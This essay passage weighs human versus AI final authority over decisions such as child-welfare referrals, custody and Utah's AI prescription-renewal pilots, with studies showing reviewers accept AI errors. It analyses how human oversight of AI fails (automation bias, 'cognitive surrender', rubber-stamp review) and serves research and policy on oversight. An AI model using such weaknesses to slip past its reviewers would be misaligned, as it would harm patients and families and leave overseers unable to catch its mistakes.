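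Huq distinguishes an interest in taking part from an interest in giving reasons. Someone may give reasons to correct a factual error or to ask for an exception to the usual rule. Huq was writing in 2020 about tools that classify people from data, whereas a current LLM could change its recommendation in response to the mother's reasons.

Taking part for its own sake is harder to provide. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, people rated the AI as more empathetic than professional canvassers, so an AI system might well make the mother feel that it had listened. Someone who values recognition could reply that the feeling isn't enough and another person must actually have paid attention to her.

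But human attention isn't always welcome. Huq, whom Coglianese quotes at length, describes what a hearing can be like in an overloaded welfare or criminal justice system. A powerful stranger goes through your flaws, ranks you in a hurry and may dislike you. A machine's impersonal decision might protect dignity better. Coglianese adds that eBay customers who use its automated tool to settle a dispute are more likely to return than customers who have never had a dispute. A dispute over a purchase isn't much like one over a child, but the mother might find it easier to admit something shameful to a system that can't look down on her.

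She may also care more about getting a correct decision than about having a person make it. Suppose social workers wrongly close 12 of every 100 referrals like hers and an AI system wrongly closes 6. If she wants the parenting programme and chooses the AI system, it would be odd to force a human decision on her for the sake of her dignity. Recognition therefore seems to support a right to a human hearing, which she can waive, more than a rule that people must always decide. She can't set aside the other grounds so easily, because the public also has an interest in who exercises power over its members.

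Even if the mother insists on being heard by a person, that person need not make the decision. A social worker could listen to her and pass on what she said to an AI system. The hearing would be hollow if nothing she said could affect the decision. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the EU's existing right "has failed on all counts", including its aim of protecting dignity. He would supplement or replace the person "in the loop", who takes part in each decision, with people before, after and above the loop. For the mother, that could mean a say in the system's rules, a person to hear her appeal and a public body to supervise the arrangement.

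Huq, too, rejects a general right to a human decision. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which Coglianese explains as one that respects due process, privacy and equality. But Huq's argument concerns decisions, such as those on welfare claims and bail, that officials make in large numbers and with enough past data to predict outcomes well. It leaves out many matters that courts now settle by trial, so it may not conflict with the case for human juries.

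### Facts and judgments in a custody dispute

None of these grounds seems to apply to every decision. In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security expert Schneier (2025) distinguishes fact-based decisions from judgment-based ones. He would choose AI "in a second" if it were better at telling whether a tumour is cancerous. But he thinks there is no single right answer on immigration policy, or in a conflict between one person's right to play music and another's right to quiet. Those decisions depend on what a society values. He expects AI to eventually beat people at fact-based tasks, as computers have at chess, while value judgments probably remain with humans.

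A dispute about where a child should live involves both questions of fact and value judgments. In an invented case, Ruth and Daniel have separated, and a court must decide which of them their eight-year-old daughter, Hana, will live with. Daniel lives near her school but is recovering from alcoholism. Ruth is moving to another city. Whether Daniel has been drinking is a question of fact, and an AI system could estimate the chance that he will start again. Weighing that risk against the importance of Hana's school and friends requires a value judgment.

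Suppose the system puts the risk of relapse at 15%, and everyone trusts it. Let *B* be the benefit to Hana of staying if Daniel remains sober, and *H* the harm to her if he relapses, both compared with moving away. On average, she would do better with Daniel if

0.85 × *B* > 0.15 × *H*

This holds as long as *H* is less than about 5.7 times *B*. A judge who thinks a relapse would be three times as bad as staying would be good should leave Hana with Daniel, while one who thinks it would be ten times as bad should send her to live with Ruth. The two judges agree about the facts, and they could not find out whose values are right by making the AI system more accurate.

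Better information can still end their disagreement. If further investigation lowered the risk to 5%, both judges would leave Hana with Daniel as long as neither put *H* at more than 19 times *B*. As predictions get closer to certainty, fewer cases should depend on differences in values like this one.

Fact and judgment are also harder to separate in practice than they seem. Somebody had to decide that the system should predict a relapse and not, say, how lonely Hana would be in a new city, and whether one drink at a wedding counts as a relapse. A system that only reported facts could still influence the judge through value judgments she never noticed.

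Professionals use some of their social skills to establish facts rather than to make judgments. If Hana says she "doesn't mind" where she lives, the judge needs to know whether she means it. Working that out takes considerable social understanding, but it is a question about what Hana thinks, and an AI system might one day answer it better than the judge.

Schneier's distinction doesn't by itself show that humans should make the value judgments. If a question has no right answer, neither an AI system nor a judge can be better at finding it. The reason for choosing the judge must be something else, most likely legitimacy. But legitimacy might favour parliament over the judge, whose view that a relapse would be three or ten times as bad is only her own. Parliament could debate how to weigh such risks and have an AI system apply the result to every family. Schneier suggests a similar arrangement,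 in which people work out the rules, and machines apply them and send the hard cases back.

In a comment on Schneier's essay, Keith Douglas asked what we should do if someone claims that a system is better at an ethical matter. If we would look at the evidence and might change our minds, our objection was at least partly about how well the system performs.

### Which jobs Americans would keep for people

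In their October 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tried to find out how much resistance to AI is performance-based and how much is principle-based. They surveyed 2,357 US adults who matched the adult population in age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarises the paper in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

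The survey covered 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of them twice, first considering AI as it is now and then imagining AI that could do the job better than people and at lower cost. Opposition that disappeared in the second rating was presumably performance-based. Friis and Riley also developed a scale of moral repugnance, which measures how far people think using AI in a job is wrong in itself, whatever the benefits.

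The public supported automating about 30% of occupations with today's AI and 58% with an imagined AI that was better and cheaper. Support for using AI to help workers instead of replacing them was already too high to rise much. HBS Working Knowledge's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) puts it at 94% for today's AI and nearly 96% for the imagined AI.

The occupations fell into roughly these groups:

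| Public attitude to automation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Morally acceptable, with support growing as AI improves | Clerks, transportation planners, data entry keyers |
| Ambivalent, even if AI is better and cheaper | Nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians, bakers |
| Morally repugnant (about 12% of occupations) | Clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes, artists |

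School psychologists, probably the closest to social workers of the jobs mentioned, fell into what Friis and Riley call a "moral friction zone", where AI can do the work but people reject its use.

Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, but their figures for occupations support a weaker claim. At first, people did not support automation in 70% of occupations. When they imagined better, cheaper AI, that share fell to 42%, which means they came to support automation in 40% of the occupations where they initially had not. Support may also have grown in the remaining occupations, but not enough to change the result.

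That leaves 42% of occupations that the public wouldn't automate even then. If these include all of the 12% that people found repugnant, the other 30% don't fit either kind of objection very well. Perhaps participants doubted that an AI system could run a nuclear reactor more safely than people do, or perhaps they worried about bakers' jobs. It is also unclear whether better performance or lower cost changed people's minds, because the survey changed both at once.

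The repugnant jobs don't all match the grounds for human authority either. Recognition could explain why clergy, therapists and childcare workers are on the list, because a person's attention seems to be part of what they provide. But neither accountability nor legitimacy explains why athletes are. People may just think that a race between machines misses the point of athletics. The survey also can't show who people think should have the final say in a particular decision, because it was about replacing or helping workers in whole occupations.

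### What opinion can show about a moral claim

Other researchers separate the two kinds of objection without varying how good the AI is. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) sorts people's written explanations into cost-benefit reasoning, which weighs outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, which treats some acts as having value in themselves. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons by agreement with three statements, one of which is that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone could agree only because machines make mistakes, so agreement doesn't show that they would still object to a perfect machine. Friis and Riley's method is better in this respect because they had participants imagine a superior machine.

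Their survey is good evidence that many people sincerely object on principle. It didn't focus on people's own occupations, so these objections aren't just an excuse professionals use to protect their jobs. But the answers were hypothetical, and Riley warns that people may become less comfortable once automation starts.

Surveys can't show that the objections are right, because majorities have found harmless things repugnant before, including marriage between people of different races. Growing acceptance wouldn't show that they are wrong, either. Huq may well be right to expect that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to our children, but they could have got used to a real loss.

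Public opinion matters more for some grounds than for others. If legitimacy comes from democratic authorisation, voters' wishes help determine whether an AI system has any authority, although voters would have to express them through elections and laws. If recognition is a right that the mother can waive, her own wishes matter much more than the average American's. Public opinion has much less bearing on role-reversibility, because an AI system has no child to lose, however much public support it has.

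## The argument for letting AI decide, and the evidence on human review

People who care mainly about results can give the final say on each task to professionals or AI, whichever decides better, instead of choosing one for a whole occupation. For example, an AI system might be the right choice for deciding whether to renew a mother's blood pressure tablets even if it can't interpret her silence, because that task needs few of the abilities on the OECD's social interaction scale.

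Under this view, AI could take over some decisions long before it understands people as well as a social worker does. But if social workers still interpreted silences better than any AI system in 2050, they would keep the decisions that depend on that skill, whatever AI had achieved elsewhere. This isn't a reply to people who object on principle, but it raises the question of how many extra mistakes they would accept to have a person decide.

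### Decisions that come late or not at all

The case for letting AI decide soon is strongest where people now get a bad decision or none. Suppose that 1,000 patients run out of a regular medicine each month. Doctors get 98% of renewals right but reach only 800 patients in time, while an AI system gets 95% right and reaches everyone. The doctors make 16 mistakes and leave 200 patients without an answer. The AI system makes 50 mistakes, 34 more than the doctors, but answers everyone. It does less harm overall if a mistake is less than about six times as bad as leaving a patient without an answer (200 ÷ 34).

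*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists provider shortages and cost among the problems the US state's pilot addresses. Matt Pavelle, co-founder of Doctronic, the company behind the first such system, makes a larger claim in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. He attributes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and about 30% of that problem to "friction" in getting a prescription. He has a product to sell, and his examples of friction include being unable to afford the medicine, which a faster renewal wouldn't fix.

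The comparison is also based on a shortage that a government could reduce by hiring more doctors or social workers, and a cheap AI system gives it an excuse not to. That is a fair worry about policy, but new staff would arrive too late for a patient whose tablets run out this week.

### What an override adds

Many people would prefer a compromise in which AI proposes and a person has the final say. It is tempting to think that this can only improve on the AI system, since the person can leave its good decisions alone and correct the bad ones. Whether it does so depends on the cases in which the person overrides it:

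change in accuracy = *r*(*h* − *a*)

Here *r* is the share of all cases that the person overrides, *h* is the share of those cases that the person gets right, and *a* is the share of those cases that the AI system would have got right. The other cases don't affect the result, because the AI system's answer stands either way.

Given only the files of the 100 mothers who fell silent, an AI system would answer "no" every time and get 60 right. If the social worker overrides it for the 25 mothers she knows weren't ready to decide, she is right in all 25 cases, where the AI would have been wrong, so accuracy rises by 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 25 percentage points, to 85%.

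Suppose she also overrides the system on a hunch for 20 of the 50 mothers she knows nothing special about. Of those 50, 35 meant no. If her hunches are no better than chance, she will be right in 30% of these 20 cases, and the system would have been right in 70%. Her guesses therefore lower accuracy by 8 points (0.20 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.08), although she still helps when she overrides the system using what she knows.

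When a decision has only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, so *h* = 1 − *a*. Overrides then help only if the AI system is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. A reviewer has to be good at spotting the system's mistakes, but she doesn't have to be more accurate than the system overall.

The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If wrongly closing a referral could endanger a child, while wrongly leaving one open means an unneeded second visit, a reviewer who prevents a few wrong closures may be worth having even if she lowers the system's accuracy. The formula doesn't apply where there is no agreed right answer, as with the value judgments in a custody dispute.

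### People and AI on the same task

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment that used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI system that was equally accurate on each. Two of the tasks came out very differently:

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | Change from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | −4 points |
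| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | +17 points |

The override rates in this example are invented, but they would produce exactly those results. If people overrode the AI system on 20% of the hotel reviews, and were right about 40% of those while the system would have been right about 60%, accuracy would fall by 4 percentage points. If they overrode it on 25% of the birds, and were right about 84% of those while the system would have been right about 16%, accuracy would rise by 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than an AI system at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

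The pattern held across their meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the human-AI systems in their data, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. They measured the differences in Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Comparison | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
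| People with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 |

A professional who starts using AI will usually make better decisions. But when the AI is better than she is, giving her the final say tends to produce worse decisions than letting the AI decide alone. Showing people the system's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, although designers often rely on these features to keep reviewers alert.

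The experiments behind this average are all old now, and their results varied greatly. Many of the participants were paid online workers, not professionals. Comparing the human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the better performer in a small experiment may have been lucky.

A trial with doctors gave a similar result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with it scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The doctors evidently didn't use much of what the model could have told them, though an LLM is better suited to a case that someone has already written up than to a patient.

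Almost none of these tasks depended on social context. Detecting a fake hotel review involves judging deception, but it doesn't require watching the person who wrote it. If the pattern carries over to social judgments, giving people the final say should help most where they are still clearly better than AI, such as in following a child's gaze or knowing when to speak. It should help least, and might do harm, on questions like what most Americans think of eating in class. No trial seems to have tested this on a decision like the social worker's.

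### Accepting a wrong answer

An AI system that is usually right can still lead people to accept its mistakes. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure this automation bias in physicians. The researchers recruited doctors in Pakistan and ran the trial between June and August 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

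All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group got sound suggestions, while the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, about 70% of participants consulted the model.

In his newsletter AI-Rx, Patel reports that doctors who saw flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on average, while the others scored 84.9%. He describes this as a 14-point drop, which may include a statistical adjustment, since the averages differ by only 11.6 points. The leading diagnosis from doctors who saw flawed suggestions was also right less often, by 18.3 points.

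Patel describes this as the effect of exposure to AI, but the trial compared doctors given good AI advice with doctors given bad AI advice. Because no group worked without AI, the trial doesn't show that the doctors would have done better alone. It does show that training and complete freedom to reject the AI's advice weren't enough to protect them from its errors.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School did include people without AI. They call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from using a calculator or a satnav, where someone deliberately hands over one part of a task.

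In three experiments, 1,372 people answered puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short justification.

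In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. Having the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Among people who consulted the chatbot, 79.8% followed it when it was wrong and 92.7% when it was right. They therefore overrode 20.2% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its right ones. If people kept overriding at those rates, the effect of their review would depend on *p*, the AI system's own accuracy:

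change in accuracy ≤ 0.202 × (1 − *p*) − 0.073 × *p*

The change can be smaller than this because someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. In the terms of the override formula:

| AI alone (*p*) | Overridden (*r*) | Person right, at most (*h*) | AI right (*a*) | Best possible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.8% | 73% | 27% | +6.5 points |
| 70% | 11.2% | 54% | 46% | +1.0 points |
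| 95% | 7.9% | 13% | 87% | −5.9 points |

These people could be useful reviewers even of a system that was much better at the puzzles than they were, as long as its accuracy was below about 73%. Above that, they would change more right answers to wrong ones than they corrected. In practice the rates probably wouldn't stay the same, since people may learn to trust a better system, but then they would also catch fewer of its remaining mistakes.

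Time pressure lowered accuracy in the second experiment. In the third, immediate feedback and payment for right answers raised it. People still followed wrong advice in both experiments. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it, and those who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence were less likely to.

A social worker on a home visit who has just watched a mother look at the floor has evidence of her own, so she might be harder to sway than someone who has only a logic puzzle and a confident answer. But she can't check the meaning of a silence in a minute, as she could a puzzle. If people accept a mistake that simple arithmetic would expose, they could easily accept a plausible misreading of a silence.

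### Blame without control

If reviewers miss many errors, a rule that requires human review may reassure the public without protecting it. Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that most people can't do the job these policies give them. They can't reliably tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, and they follow some of the bad and reject some of the good.

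Green thinks the policies can then make things worse. An agency that couldn't otherwise justify using a flawed or controversial algorithm can adopt it by promising that a person will watch over it. When something goes wrong, that person gets the blame, although the agency chose the algorithm and a company built it.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a heavily automated system, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers. Elish wrote in a 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, that the human "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions".

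Suppose an AI system drafts 60 referral decisions a day and a social worker has three minutes to approve each one. She approves closing the mother's case, and a child later comes to harm. Her name is on the decision, and the records show she could have rejected it. An inquiry might well find her at fault, though nobody could properly examine 60 families' circumstances in a day.

This complicates the argument that humans should have the final say because they can be held accountable, since punishing the social worker doesn't fix what caused the mistake. Green proposes shifting the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works, and the public would be able to examine both. For the social worker's agency, that could mean measuring how often staff override the system and how often those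 overrides are correct.

### Giving reviewers a real chance

Defenders of human review can reply that these failures happened because reviewers lacked time, information of their own or real power to refuse. The power to refuse is not enough by itself, since the doctors in Pakistan had it and still failed. But better information did help in a later randomised trial.

In that trial, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. For three of the cases, its advice contained serious errors that had been deliberately inserted. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light showing how far to trust the advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw the advice alone.

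The traffic light probably worked by directing the doctors' attention to the cases that needed checking. In terms of the formula, a good warning concentrates overrides on cases where *a* is low. But the ratings came from three other LLMs, so this was partly AI checking AI, and a mistake that all the models shared would have got a green light. That is a real risk for social judgments, because different models' errors about American norms tended to go in the same direction.

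Airlines have had longer to work on the problem. The Straits Times reports that they teach pilots how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand at times to keep their skills. It also cites a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road, so having a person behind the wheel does not replace that training.

People and AI could also divide the work in advance instead of both making the whole decision. An AI system might check a family's eligibility for a programme and find free places, while the social worker alone judged whether the mother wanted to join. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected tried a fixed division like this. In those, people and AI together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

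Proper review takes time, which limits how widely it can be used. If the social worker needs 40 minutes to check a decision that takes her 45 minutes to make, the AI system saves her only five minutes, and families on the waiting list wait almost as long as before. An agency under pressure to see more families will be tempted to cut the review to three minutes.

### Where authority has begun to move

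Arbitration, in which a private judge settles a dispute, has adopted AI cautiously. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone, without live witnesses. It analyses the claims and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator reviews the draft and issues the final decision. A reviewer who starts from a finished draft may be prone to the same bias as the doctors.

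Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a regulator to relax a state rule for one company, for up to 12 months at a time. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

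Doctronic's system checks a patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and changes in health, and decides whether to recommend a renewal. A system from another company, Nolla Health, began writing first-time prescriptions for acne on 5 October 2026, using a scan of the patient's face and a medical history, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

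| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI may handle | Renewals of about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days | Diagnosis of mild or moderate acne in adults, and a choice of eight creams and gels |
| What is excluded | New prescriptions, changes of dose, controlled substances | Pills, and every other condition |
| Review at first | A doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist | A doctor approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients |
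| Review later | The company checks 10% of cases, then a random sample | A doctor reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they go out, then at least 10% once a month |

The office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. This is close to the task-by-task view, but it also considers the severity of mistakes. A system must also hand a case to a person if the patient asks, if information conflicts, or if a condition seems to be getting worse.

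So far Doctronic's system has less authority than the publicity suggests. According to the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a doctor still had to approve every renewal the system recommended in October 2026. The company originally needed 250 renewals in total to move to the next phase. It now needs 250 in each group of drugs and the office's approval.

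In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot agreement only after it was made, and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state noted in its reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the office refused, saying the system was operating safely and at the standard of care. It later removed two drugs from the list and set up a working group with the board. Nolla met with the board before starting its own pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the review of its prescriptions.

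### Whose name is on the prescription

Patients in Utah keep their usual right to sue. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and running its system. Companies in the prescribing pilots must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and they can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of service. But the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

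Every prescription also carries the name and licence of a human doctor, which is accurate as long as a doctor approves each one. Once a system sends prescriptions by itself, the named doctor will answer for decisions she may never have seen, which is very close to Elish's crumple zone. The insurance and the company's liability should mean a harmed patient gets paid, but they may not protect the doctor's reputation. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, an article by lawyers on JD Supra, describes the law on liability for AI's part in care decisions as unsettled and advises providers to assess their own exposure.

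### Agreement as a test of accuracy

Fierce Healthcare reports results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor didn't agree and asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate.

The second doctor therefore sided with the AI system in about two-thirds of the disagreements (6 of the 9 percentage points). If the second doctors were right, the first doctors' overrides lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points (0.09 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −0.03). Even so, a needless request for a blood test usually does less harm than a dangerous renewal, and on these figures the review is worth having if a wrong renewal is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary delay.

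It is harder to say whether 91% agreement means the system is good. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors also saw the AI system's recommendation before giving their opinion, so automation bias may have raised the figure. People who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot agreed with about 80% of its wrong answers. At that rate, even a system that was always wrong could get fairly high agreement. Doctors checking prescriptions are presumably more careful, but Utah uses agreement rates to decide when a system can operate with less review, so weak review could help a system qualify.

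The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI system had gathered. If it failed to ask about something important, both reviewers could agree with it and all three could be wrong. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses part of this problem by considering whether to require access to patients' existing health records. It also compares the information the system has with what doctors ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is sensible because a busy doctor may also renew a prescription without reading the whole record.

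In the other 28% of cases, the AI system declined to recommend a renewal. Doctors agreed with 69% of these decisions and thought 31% were too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This might get medicine to more people, but it could also lead the system to approve some renewals that doctors thought it was right to decline.

About three months into the pilot, the office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents. An outside team that deliberately tried to make the system misbehave had found potential weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. The main argument for the pilot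 is that it helps patients avoid gaps in their treatment, but it isn't yet clear how many have.

Even a routine renewal can require social understanding. Doctronic's list includes psychiatric medicines, and a patient renewing an antidepressant might tell the system she is fine because she is ashamed to say otherwise or afraid of losing the prescription. The rules require the system to pass her to a person if her condition is getting worse, but to do that it would first have to recognize that her answer may be false.
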